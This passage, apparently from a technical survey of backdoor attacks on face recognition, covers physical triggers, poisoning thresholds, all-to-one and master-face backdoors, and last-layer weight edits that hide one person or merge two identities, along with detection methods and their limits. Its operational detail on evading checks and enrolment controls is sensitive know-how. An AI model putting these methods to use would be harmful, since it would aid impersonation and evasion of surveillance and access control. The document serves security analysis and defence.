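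The researchers also pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas into clean photographs and trained on the edited images. The real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues, however, had found that they also needed real photographs. The two studies used different networks, datasets and poison rates, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

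The high success rates were achieved under conditions that favored the attacker. With a poison rate of 25 percent and about 430 clean training photographs, the attacker added about 140 poisoned pictures, all under one name, to about 43 genuine photographs of the target. Anyone who glanced through the folder would have noticed the attack. The test photographs also showed the same ten volunteers whose pictures had poisoned the training data. The study is therefore good evidence that a known employee can pass as a colleague, but weaker evidence that a stranger can. The earlier test with five friends used new faces, and its results were more mixed.

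Automatic defences did not make up for the lack of a human check. Wenger and colleagues tried four that earlier researchers had developed against digital triggers. Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished network for signs of a backdoor, flagged 60 percent of the networks poisoned with dots, 30 percent of those with tape, 10 percent of those with sunglasses and none of those with other triggers. Two methods that look for poisoned training pictures found about 40 to 55 percent of them. When the researchers deleted the pictures found by one of these methods, Spectral Signatures, and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. The fourth method, which checks each incoming picture, caught between 11 and 41 percent of those with triggers. These defences rely on triggers producing unusual activity inside the network, but the network's response to ordinary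 objects such as a bandana or a pair of sunglasses overlaps heavily with its response to clean pictures.

Some later defences focus on natural triggers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) identified the object behind a backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, within five guesses 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for trying out candidates.

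### When the trigger is slightly wrong

Experiments usually test a backdoor with the same trigger that was used in training. A real intruder may hold a printed pattern too low, or her hair may cover part of it. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured how much such differences matter. They used other researchers' published backdoored network, which recognises 2,622 people and reacts to a square pattern at a fixed place in the image. With the pattern exactly as in training, the network classified 89 percent of test images as the target person. They then shifted, rotated, resized, covered or recoloured the pattern by increasing amounts.

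Moving the pattern and covering part of it reduced the attack's success rate the most. Shrinking it was worse for the attacker than enlarging it. Covering the middle or upper left of the square reduced success much faster than covering the same area elsewhere. Changes in sharpness had almost no effect, and image compression changed the result by about one percentage point. A few changes helped the attack, such as moving the pattern towards the centre of the picture. Changes too slight for a person to see never brought the success rate below half.

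When the trigger failed, the network nearly always identified the wearer correctly. If an employee tried to enter as the director but placed the pattern badly, the system would therefore record the employee's own name.

Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the pattern next to their faces in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those for digital triggers with the same shift or rotation, although the network was usually less confident. The volunteers could see themselves on a screen with a red frame showing where to hold the pattern. An intruder at an office door would not have this frame and would probably position the pattern less accurately.

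This problem affects a printed square more than glasses, because glasses sit in nearly the same place on every face. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers mostly from the front, but they also trained on flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the pictures, and their backdoors survived blur, compression and noise. The two studies are easier to reconcile if varying the trigger more in training makes the backdoor tolerate more variation later. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, likewise found that attacks with a fixed trigger become unreliable when its appearance or position changes, and they considered using this as a defence.

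That defence may not last. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger for general image classifiers so that variants absent from the training data would also activate the backdoor. On a standard set of small images in ten classes, the original trigger worked 99.5 percent of the time and the new variants 97.1 percent. Variants picked at random from the same family worked 75 percent of the time, and unrelated patterns 10 percent, the chance level. The study did not test faces, and its triggers were digital.

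A trigger that tolerates too much variation is also a problem for the attacker, because other people may set it off by accident. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never activated their backdoors. Dao and colleagues, however, found that when the intended intruder wore an object resembling the trigger, the classifier still took him for the target in about half of cases if the trigger was a fake beard, but in under 1 percent if it was sunglasses. When other volunteers wore the real trigger, the classifier mistook them for the target 12 to 14 percent of the time, which an adjustment to the poisoning reduced to between 2 and 4 percent. In an office where many people own sunglasses, even a few such errors might lead somebody to report a fault.

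### Triggers that are harder to see

Stickers and bandanas attract attention, so some researchers have looked for triggers that people would miss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, used lamps that flicker too fast for the eye to see. Many phone cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker appears in the photograph as coloured stripes. The attacker arranges for the victim to register under such a lamp and later stands under a similar one. The victim's picture carries the right name, which makes this a clean-label attack. With three tries allowed, the attack succeeded in up to 88 percent of cases in simulation but at most 40 percent with real lamps and phones. The attacker also has to control the lighting on both occasions.

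Makeup is an easier trigger to bring along. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to apply a makeup style to photographs, used it on 10 percent of the training images, and changed those images' labels. The attack's average success rate was 96 percent on the smaller set of faces and 99.8 percent on the larger. Simple visible patches did about as well, so the advantage of makeup is that the poisoned pictures look natural. However, the attacker has to query the victim's network during training and replace the poisoned pictures as training proceeds, which few suppliers of photographs could do. Software also applied the makeup to the test images, so the results don't show whether a person could reproduce the effect with real cosmetics under the lighting at a real door.

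### Which systems resemble these classifiers

Most deployed recognition systems are open-set and have no class for the director, so the contractor could not add pictures to it. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) points out that most published work on face backdoors treats recognition as a task with fixed classes, and cites the study by Wenger and colleagues as an example. Poisoning an open-set model requires a different attack design, and the success rates above don't apply to it.

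These backdoors are more relevant to the parts of a face system that still sort faces into fixed classes. A liveness detector, for example, has two classes, live and fake, which are set before training begins. An attacker can poison the training data by labeling pictures of a certain kind of fake as live. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) uses this approach.

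Pasquini and Böhme repeated their tests on a backdoored age classifier, which sorts faces into age bands. The trigger was meant to make any face count as under three years old. The network put somewhat less than 85 percent of faces in that band when the trigger was visible, and still put over 40 percent there when it was completely covered. The original network had been right only about 55 percent of the time, and after the poisoning nearly all of its mistakes fell into the target band, so the trigger accounted for only about half of the apparent success. An attacker who wanted to get children past an age check would choose an adult band. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy might miss the bias toward the target band, but a count of errors for each band would show it.

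A classifier can also inherit a backdoor from a network that somebody else trained. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a general-purpose face network, with makeup or altered eyebrows as the trigger. Classifiers for age, emotion and race built on that network also responded to the trigger, although the simulated attacker knew nothing about those classifiers. The researchers retrained the network directly instead of poisoning somebody else's data, so an attacker would have to be the one supplying the network.

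The remaining case is a small closed group, such as a workshop with ten staff, which could use a plain classifier much like the one Wenger and colleagues built and retrain it whenever somebody joins. The workshop would probably take the training photographs itself, so a remote attacker could not tamper with them, but the employee who manages them could. That employee would need either to slip dozens of poisoned photographs past anyone who checks the folders or to have the skill for a clean-label attack. Developers of liveness and age classifiers need far more faces than one office can supply, and buyers of the finished product seldom see the training photographs or know who labelled them.

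## Backdoors in models that compare people they never trained on

Suppose the contractor with the purple sunglasses now supplies photographs to a company that trains feature extractors for door locks. The training data includes nobody from the office that will use the lock, so he cannot label pictures with the director's name. He can only use the name of someone in the data, such as an actor whose photographs came from the web.

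### Why the old target disappears

The poisoned photographs train the model to map every face in purple sunglasses towards the actor's direction on the sphere. The model may learn this backdoor perfectly. The developer then discards the class outputs, including the actor's, and sells the extractor to an office where the actor has never enrolled. When an intruder puts on the sunglasses, his embedding lands near the actor's direction, but the matcher finds no close match among the forty employees' templates, so the door stays shut.

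An attacker who knows in advance who will enrol can try to plant what Le Roux and colleagues call a one-to-one backdoor, which links one attacker's face to one chosen victim. This is of little use against a general product, because nobody knows at training time who the customers' employees will be.

An all-to-one backdoor solves the problem by giving all faces with the trigger similar embeddings, one of which can be enrolled as a template. An accomplice enrols at the office while wearing the trigger sunglasses, and the system stores the resulting embedding under the accomplice's name. Anyone who later wears the same sunglasses should match that template.

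A little geometry shows why this works for people the network has never seen. Call the direction in which the triggered faces gather *t*. Suppose the accomplice's embedding *a*′ and the intruder's embedding *b*′, both with the trigger, each have a cosine of 0.9 with *t*, which puts them about 26 degrees away from it. They cannot then be more than about 52 degrees apart, so

cos(*a*′, *b*′) ≥ 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

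In 512 dimensions, the two embeddings will usually differ from *t* in unrelated directions, so their similarity will be close to 0.9² = 0.81. That is higher than the scores of the genuine pairs that Öztürk and colleagues show, although those scores come from a different model.

The actor's identity does not affect this calculation. The false name in the training data only trains the model to map triggered faces to the same region, and any region works as long as ordinary faces are not mapped there.

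The accomplice's template describes a face in purple sunglasses, so her bare face may not match it. She might have to wear the sunglasses to work every day or persuade someone to enrol her again.

### Closed-set methods on open-set models

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) tests whether older backdoor methods for classifiers also work in open-set face recognition. The experiments used four face recognition models (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace) and two public face datasets, LFW and WebFace. The triggers included a hat, a red square, and real and digital sunglasses. For the older methods, the researchers trained backdoored classifiers on 5 to 100 people, then used the resulting networks for open-set comparison.

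The results were poor for the attacker. With digital sunglasses as the trigger, LFW photographs and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, the networks wrongly rejected 43 to 98 percent of genuine pairs when no trigger was present. The trigger failed to produce the intended match in 22 to 97 percent of cases.

In a few cases the trigger did work. One ArcFace network with real sunglasses as the trigger missed the intended match only 1.6 percent of the time at the same FMR. But it also rejected 58 percent of genuine pairs without sunglasses, which is too many for practical use.

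The small number of people in the training data may explain this. With the hat as trigger, FaceNet's error on clean LFW pairs fell from 93 percent after training on five people to 45 percent after training on a hundred. A network can tell five people apart by a few crude differences, and learning to do so probably erases many of the finer distinctions it needs to separate people it never trained on. If so, the attack damages the extractor before the backdoor becomes useful.

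Voth and colleagues addressed this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, to one they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), a bachelor thesis that presents an earlier form of the method, describes it as a combination of two losses. One keeps the network's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other produces the false match when there is one. Training therefore penalizes the network whenever learning the backdoor disturbs its handling of ordinary faces, the damage that made the older methods useless. Dane found the method highly effective on open-set systems, and Voth and colleagues used it to train networks with both physical and digital triggers.

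However, an attacker can use this method only if he controls the training itself, because it requires changing the loss function. A company that sells finished extractors can do this, as can an employee who can change its training code, but a contractor who only supplies photographs cannot.

### Poisoned photographs alone are enough

Le Roux and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor without changing the loss. They trained extractors of five designs on a public dataset with thousands of people, using large-margin methods, and then trained each one further on poisoned data. In the changed-label version, they added a trigger to a random 5 percent of the photographs and labelled them all as one person in the dataset. One trigger was a small square of random colours in the corner of the face image, and another was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole face.

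The attack success rate is how often the extractor matched pairs of different people when both faces carried the trigger. The table gives the range across seven public test sets. The two columns of false non-match rates (FNMR) come from another test set, without triggers, at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000. The backdoored extractor in those columns is the one with the square and changed labels.

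| Extractor | FNMR before poisoning | FNMR after poisoning | Success, changed labels | Success, clean labels, square | Success, clean labels, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 9–34% |
| IRSE50 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 100% | Training failed | 36–60% |
| MobileFaceNet | 7.3% | 8.5% | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 25–62% |
| ResNet50 | 5.8% | 5.4% | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 6–23% |
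| RobFaceNet | 11.7% | 11.9% | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 44–84% |

With changed labels, both triggers worked every time on all five designs, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Some extractors improved, perhaps because of the extra training. MobileFaceNet was a partial exception, since its FNMR at a stricter FMR of one in 10,000 rose from about 15 percent to about 20 percent after poisoning with the square. A developer might notice such a change by comparing the model with an untampered copy, which a buyer does not have.

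Clean-label poisoning, which adds the trigger only to photographs of one person and leaves the name unchanged, was much weaker, as it had been for classifiers. The square succeeded only a few percent of the time, which is probably just the ordinary rate of false matches at the thresholds in this test. The stripes did better, and a larger pattern shaped like a mask reached 100 percent on MobileFaceNet, the only design it was tested on. A trigger that covers more of the face probably leaves less of the person to recognise, so the network has to learn the trigger instead.

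These results seem to contradict those of Voth and colleagues, since both teams trained networks on poisoned photographs. The most likely explanation is the rest of the training data. Voth and colleagues' classifiers learned to separate at most a hundred people, while Le Roux and colleagues retained the full large-margin task with thousands. That task kept the network's representations of ordinary faces stable while it learned the trigger. The first part of Voth and colleagues' loss has roughly the same purpose. The two studies also differ in other ways, and neither varied this factor on its own over the whole range.

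Software added these triggers to the images, so the perfect scores are also weak evidence that a real object would work in front of a camera. The thresholds were probably far looser than those behind a phone's false match rate of one in a million, because on the harder test sets the extractors misjudged several pairs in a hundred even without triggers. Two triggered faces that match at such a threshold might not match at a strict one. How much of the attack survives the detector and the liveness check is a separate question.

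### How few poisoned pictures will do

A poison rate of 5 percent is hard for an attacker to achieve when the dataset has millions of photographs. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the rate in steps, using MobileFaceNet, the square and changed labels. They trained the network in batches of 1,024 photographs, adjusting its weights after each batch. The last column, calculated from the poison rate, gives the average number of poisoned photographs per batch.

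| Poison rate | Attack success across seven test sets | Poisoned photographs per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 51 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 99.9–100% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 96.1–99.3% | 1 |
| 0.05% | 99.5–100% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.4–4.2% | 0.1 |

The attack still succeeds more than 99 percent of the time at 0.05 percent, but it fails almost completely at 0.01 percent. The slightly lower figures at 0.1 percent probably reflect chance variation between training runs.

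Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to forgetting. If poisoned photographs fall into batches at random, about 40 percent of batches contain at least one when the poison rate is 0.05 percent, but only about 10 percent do when it is 0.01 percent. At the lower rate, the network goes through about ten batches between poisoned ones. None of these trains it to respond to the square, and each shifts the weights a little, so the network loses what it had learned about the square before it sees another poisoned photograph.

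Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment varied only the poison rate. A lower rate means both longer gaps between poisoned batches and fewer poisoned photographs, so the results don't show which matters more. Training with smaller or larger batches at a fixed poison rate would help separate the two effects. If forgetting is the main cause, the critical rate should depend on the developer's batch size, which an outside contractor does not know.

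The drop is more surprising because pasted glasses worked around 90 percent of the time on the classifier that Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked, also at a poison rate of roughly 0.01 percent. But their glasses covered much more of the face than the small square, and their network had fixed classes, so the critical rate found with one extractor and one trigger may not hold for other extractors and triggers.

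The attack still requires many photographs. In a dataset of five million, 0.05 percent is 2,500, all under one person's name. Le Roux and colleagues therefore advise developers to use large datasets with many people and to limit the number of photographs per person. A limit of 500 would keep each person's share of such a dataset to at most 0.01 percent, the rate at which the attack failed.

### One face that opens every account

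An attacker would much prefer a backdoor that needs no accomplice. One such backdoor is a version of the "master face", researchers' term for a face that matches many people who enrolled normally. An intruder wears the trigger, and the system accepts him as whichever user he claims to be.

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) demonstrates this on one type of network. In its scenario, the attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer and so controls the whole process. The trigger is the attacker's own face rather than an object.

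The target was a Siamese network, which passes two photographs through identical copies of a feature extractor, one for each photograph. Each copy produces a list of numbers. The network takes the absolute differences between the two lists and passes them to two further layers of neurons, which return the probability that both photographs show the same person. The system accepts the pair if this probability is above one half.

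Normal training uses pairs of photographs correctly labelled "same" or "different". In 1 to 3 percent of the pairs, Guo and colleagues replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". The training photographs came from 8,077 people. In the test, the attacker tried to pass as each of 5,749 other people who were not in the training data, with one photograph per person. Three of the researchers took turns as the attacker. Each supplied ten pictures for training and three new ones for the test, taken with different cameras and in different light.

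With 1 percent of pairs poisoned, a single attempt succeeded 56 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the attacker and the picture. With 3 percent poisoned, it succeeded 85 to 98 percent of the time. One attacker did worst with a picture taken from the side, probably because most of his training pictures showed him from the front. With 3 percent poisoned and three attempts, one for each picture, all three attackers succeeded about 99 percent of the time. An untampered network accepted the same pictures less than 2 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94.5 percent without the backdoor and between 93.1 and 94.4 percent with it. A second test with frames from online videos gave similar results.

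Le Roux and colleagues tried to do the same with their five large-margin extractors and largely failed. In one version, they put the trigger on random photographs and shuffled the names; in another, they kept the names correct but added a term to the loss that pulled triggered and ordinary embeddings together. The highest success rate in any test was 15.2 percent. It came from a GhostFaceNetV2 extractor, already the least accurate design, so part of it may be ordinary false matches. With shuffled names, the rate on three of the other designs was almost zero.

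The two kinds of system differ in which parts can contain a backdoor. Guo and colleagues left the feature extractor unchanged and trained only the last two layers, which decide whether two faces match and could learn a special rule for one face. In the systems that Le Roux and colleagues studied, the matcher is a fixed formula, the cosine, with no weights to tamper with, so the master face would have to be close to everybody's template on the sphere.

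There is little room for that. Suppose the enrolled templates are all perpendicular to one another, as random directions nearly are. The squares of the cosines between one embedding and all these templates can add up to no more than 1. If the embedding matches *k* templates at a threshold τ, then

*k* × τ² ≤ 1, so *k* ≤ 1/τ².

If different people's templates were exactly perpendicular, a master face could match at most six people at a threshold of 0.4, however large the gallery is. A backdoored extractor could exceed this limit only by tilting everyone's template a little towards the master face. Raising every template's similarity to the master face to 0.4 would raise the typical similarity between strangers from about 0 to about 0.4² = 0.16. That is still below the threshold, but it leaves less margin against false matches. Real templates are not exactly perpendicular, so these numbers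 are only a guide, but they fit the finding that the master face attack scored highest on extractors whose training had gone badly.

The extractors trained with shuffled names failed to produce master faces, but they matched 95.5 to 100 percent of pairs when Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on both faces, as in an all-to-one attack. This is probably because a triggered photograph with a random name gives the network nothing to learn about identity, so the network does best by mapping all such photographs to the same neutral point, away from everyone. An attacker and an accomplice who both wore the trigger would then match each other, but a triggered face would not match other people's ordinary photographs, as a master face must.

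Shuffled names also weaken the advice to limit the number of photographs per person, because an attacker can spread the poisoned pictures over thousands of people, a few under each name, so that no single folder looks unusual. Whether this works at poison rates far below 5 percent is an open question.

### How much the need for an accomplice limits the threat

On large-margin extractors, the backdoor that works requires someone to enrol with the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their threat model, and how serious it is depends mostly on who watches the enrolment.

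Having an official take the picture is a strong barrier to this attack. A passport clerk asks applicants to remove sunglasses, and a custody officer would not photograph a suspect with a coloured square on his cheek. The attacker would need either a trigger that looks like part of the face, such as makeup, or the official's cooperation. The accomplice in the photo also takes a personal risk, because the system records every later entry by an intruder under her name.

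At a supervised office, the attack often adds little, because an employee who wants to let a stranger in can hold the door open. The backdoor does let her admit several people, repeatedly, while she is somewhere else. If the door also requires a card, the intruder needs hers or a copy. With or without a card, he gets only the access that she has, so a junior employee's template does not open the server room, and an accomplice cannot give a thief access to another customer's bank account.

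Unsupervised enrolment makes the attack much easier. When people register from home on their own phones, nobody asks them to take anything off, and the accomplice can be anyone who is allowed to open an account. For example, if a delivery company checks its couriers' faces before each shift, one person with a clean record could enrol with the trigger and rent the account to others who would fail the background check. The company could no longer be sure who was at the customer's door, even though no courier's account had been stolen.

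An innocent person can also become the accomplice. If the trigger is an object that people really wear, somebody may enrol in it by chance. Suppose one employee in 500 does so at a company with 1,000 staff and a door that compares each face with every template. The chance that at least one suitable template exists is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000 ≈ 0.86.

The intruder then needs no inside help. But a common object also makes discovery more likely, because the system will match two employees who own the same glasses to each other, and one of them may complain when it misidentifies her.

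An attacker with a willing accomplice may not need a backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the student who sells copies of a pattern provides the same inside help, but nobody has to tamper with the model. The backdoor's advantage is that the trigger can be smaller and look more ordinary.

Unlike impersonation, evasion should not require an accomplice. A trigger that moves a face into the reserved region also moves it away from that person's own template. A wanted man who wore the trigger past a live watchlist camera might raise no alert, even though the police took his watchlist photograph themselves. Le Roux and colleagues studied only impersonation, so their success rates do not measure how often evasion would work.

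## Backdoors made by editing a model's weights

An attacker who can change the weights of a finished network can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, and a wanted person doesn't have to wear a trigger past every camera. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) planted backdoors that act on chosen people whatever they wear. They did this without any training, using one calculation from photographs of those people to change only the network's last layer.

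One of their backdoors, Shattered Class, makes photographs of one person stop matching each other. It could hide that person from a watchlist, or prevent police from linking footage of an unknown person from different street cameras. The other, Merged Classes, makes photographs of two people match. It could let one of them travel on the other's passport, or give one a false alibi for a burglary if a camera elsewhere records the other at the time.

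### Making a person stop matching himself

Both backdoors use projection, which flattens a space along one direction, much as a lamp directly overhead flattens an object into its shadow on the floor. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and two photographs of the wanted man gave

(0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995).

Both arrows point almost straight up. The angle between them is about 11 degrees, and its cosine is 0.98, so the system reports a match. Projecting away the vertical axis sets the last number to zero and leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). The system then scales each arrow back to length one, which gives (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). These point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

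The projection removed what the two photographs had in common and kept only the small difference between them, which the scaling then enlarged. In a real model, the attacker averages the embeddings of several photographs to find the person's typical direction and projects along it. What remains of each embedding probably depends on things like pose and lighting. In 512 dimensions, the remainders of photographs taken on different occasions point in largely unrelated directions, so their similarity falls to around zero, as it is for strangers, rather than to −1. Two successive frames of one video would still match, because their remainders are nearly the same.

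Other people's embeddings barely move, because in 512 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the wanted man's direction. Their component along it is typically about 0.044, the square root of 1/512. If two embeddings have similarity *c* and the same component *h* along the removed direction, their similarity after the projection is

(*c* − *h*²) / (1 − *h*²).

For two photographs of an unrelated employee, with *c* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.044, this gives 0.699. For two of the wanted man, with *c* = 0.98 and *h*² = 0.99, it gives −1. For two of a brother who resembles him, with *c* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.5, the similarity drops to 0.6, which might make the brother fail a strict check.

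### Making two people match

Let the impostor's direction be (1, 0, 0) and the victim's (0, 1, 0). They are perpendicular, as strangers' embeddings usually are. The difference between them is (1, −1, 0), and projecting along it sends both to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each person then matches the other's template.

This removes the main obstacle to the all-to-one backdoor, which is that an accomplice must enrol with the trigger. The victim enrols normally, perhaps years later and under supervision, and the impostor gets the victim's access instead of an accomplice's.

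Merging also lowers the similarity between different photographs of the victim. The shared point lies only about 0.71 from the centre of the sphere, while the differences between individual photographs stay the same size. Scaling the shortened embeddings back to length one therefore spreads the photographs out and doubles the gap between their similarity and 1. Two photographs of the victim with a similarity of 0.75 would drop to 0.5, and some pairs would fall below the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues corrected this by also stretching the space along the shared direction. More stretching makes the two people match more reliably but distorts everyone else's embeddings more.

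### How an edited model could reach a buyer

The last layer of a feature extractor usually multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights, called a matrix. A projection is also multiplication by a matrix, so an attacker can combine the two matrices into one. The edited model therefore has the same structure, size and speed as the original.

Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker downloads a free public model, edits its weights and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Developers often retrain only the last layers, so a buyer who compared the upload with the original would find changes where they expected them. The attacker needs the model's weights and some photos of the people concerned, but doesn't need training data, photos of anyone else, or knowledge of the gallery or the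 threshold.

Checking a model file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes when anyone alters the file, can show that somebody swapped the file after delivery, but not whom the change affects. *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a study of how to detect these edits, points out that a newly fine-tuned model has no earlier fingerprint for comparison.

An attacker who uploads an edited model to a public site has little control over who installs it, so a wanted man cannot count on the police choosing it. An employee of the police's supplier who has access to the finished model is a more direct threat, since the edit takes almost no computing time. A buyer who replaced the last layer with a newly trained one would probably erase the edit, because the attacker changed only the original last layer.

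### What the edits achieved

Zehavi and colleagues tested FaceNet, a design from 2015, in two versions trained on different public datasets. They calculated each edit from nine-tenths of a person's photographs and measured the edit's success on the rest. The table gives averages over 100 edits of each kind, on randomly chosen people. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions on pairs of other people's photographs, where half the pairs show the same person twice. In the harder test, the two people in each non-matching pair look alike.

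| Training data and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after shattering | Shattering success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, standard test | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, standard test | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, lookalikes | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, lookalikes | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

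The researchers then picked ten celebrities with many photographs online. They expected celebrities to be hard to hide because face datasets contain so many pictures of them. After shattering, the model failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity in 97.02 to 98.31 percent of pairs. Merging worked just as well on people who look nothing alike. The model matched photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson in 98.47 percent of pairs, and the rate for three other combinations of dissimilar people was 98.14 to 98.46 percent. In most of these tests, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

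In an earlier paper, *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) altered the weights of face networks to make them wrongly accept an impostor. Zehavi and colleagues put the method's average success rate at about 37 percent, compared with 94.82 percent for merging in the most similar setting.

The lookalike results matter more for real systems. That test uses a stricter threshold, which makes shattering easier and merging harder. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors on 5,400 pairs, which is far too few to set a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. At the stricter threshold of a phone or border gate, merging would probably succeed less often than the table suggests, and shattering more often.

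A success rate per pair also overstates how well shattering hides someone from a live camera. If each comparison has a 2.5 percent chance of a match, 20 independent comparisons have about a 40 percent chance of at least one match. The wanted man's real risk of being matched is lower, because successive video frames are far from independent and police thresholds are stricter. But the risk grows with every camera he passes and every photograph of him the police hold.

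### Several edits and newer models

Several attackers can edit the same model without knowing about each other. When Zehavi and colleagues installed shattering backdoors for all ten celebrities in one model, no backdoor's success rate fell by more than about one percentage point, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35 to 98.87 percent. With all four couples merged in one model, success rates stayed between 97.91 and 99.07 percent. Backdoors planted by training are more fragile because later training can weaken them.

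These edits can target only a limited number of people. When Khan and colleagues repeated the edits on FaceNet, merging 40 pairs of people cut accuracy from 99.8 to 89.8 percent, a drop any operator would notice. Shattering 40 people lowered it by about three percentage points. With more people, shattering became less effective, and the model began to recognise some of them again.

*Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) found that these edits are less effective on several leading pretrained systems newer than FaceNet, because their embeddings lie close to a space with fewer dimensions than the length of the list suggests. When embeddings occupy fewer dimensions, other people's embeddings may have larger components along any direction the attacker removes. But the paper also proposes a way for the attacker to overcome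 this, and calls the accidental protection a weak defence. FaceNet's success rates therefore don't carry over directly to current models, but a newer design doesn't make a model safe.

### Counting the missing direction

The basic edit lowers the rank of the extractor's last layer, which is the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can vary. Training is noisy, so the last layer of an ordinary extractor with 512 outputs almost certainly has rank 512. Each projection removes one direction, so the layer has rank 511 if one person has been shattered and rank 502 if ten have. Anyone who has the weights can check for the edit by calculating the rank, which takes moments and requires no photographs.

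Zehavi and colleagues, who proposed this check, also found a variant of the edit that passes it. A missing direction is good reason to reject a model, but a full-rank model may still contain a backdoor.

Common methods for finding backdoors mostly look for a trigger, which these edits don't have. Khan and colleagues instead compare the last layer with an earlier one that the attacker did not edit. For each pair of photographs, their detector estimates from each layer whether the faces belong to the same person, and raises an alarm if the two estimates differ sharply. It needs only 128 pairs of ordinary photographs for calibration and no clean copy of the model. With false alarms held to one in 1,000 pairs, it caught 95.6 percent of merged pairs and 92.0 percent of shattered ones across 1,000 edited models of each kind.

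Unlike the rank check, this method identifies the affected faces, so an officer could question the traveller. One false alarm in 1,000 is a lot for a busy border, since 800,000 comparisons a day would produce 800 false alarms. With false alarms limited to one in 10,000, the detector still caught 92.5 percent of merged pairs. It works less well when the two merged people look alike, and a careful impostor would choose a victim who looks like him. It also fails if the attacker alters the earlier layer as well. Khan and colleagues tested it only on FaceNet.

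### Forgetting people at their own request

Making a model unable to recognise somebody can also protect that person. Öztürk and colleagues propose doing this because data-protection law may entitle people to have a system forget them. They want to prevent, for example, a match between surveillance footage of a person and the photograph in her identity document. They call their approach adversarial forgetting because it deliberately alters the model so that it no longer recognises the chosen people.

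Öztürk and colleagues have a goal similar to shattering, but they retrain the whole network instead of editing one layer. One part of the loss keeps the network accurate on 100,000 other people, and another separates the photographs of each person to be forgotten. They compared several ways of doing this. One, called hard dispersion, pushes apart whichever photographs of a person are still most alike. Zakharov (2025) proposed it in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, after finding that older forgetting methods, designed for classifiers, left each person's embeddings largely clustered together. Öztürk and colleagues' own best method, the orthonormal frame, gives every photograph a separate fixed target on the sphere, nearly perpendicular to all the others.

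The researchers made a network forget 1,000 people who were not in its original training data. They used 80 percent of each person's photographs to do this and kept the rest for testing. The table shows how often the system still matched genuine pairs at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000. The last row starts higher partly because it uses templates averaged over several photographs.

| Genuine pairs | Original model | Hard dispersion | Orthonormal frame |
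|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, both photographs used in the forgetting | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten people, one photograph used and one new | 91.1% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| Forgotten people, both photographs new | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Other people outside the training data | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% |

The third row is the most realistic test of privacy, because people are still photographed after their request. About one pair in nine still matches, and the share rises to a third or more at a looser FMR of one in 100. In searches of a gallery of about 53,000 people, with one false alarm per 10,000 searches, the system correctly identified forgotten people at most 5 percent of the time with either method. But identification of other people outside the training data also fell, from 74.4 percent to 64.9 with hard dispersion and 55.3 with the orthonormal frame. On a larger network of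 a different type, the orthonormal frame caused almost no drop, so the size of this loss depends on the network's design.

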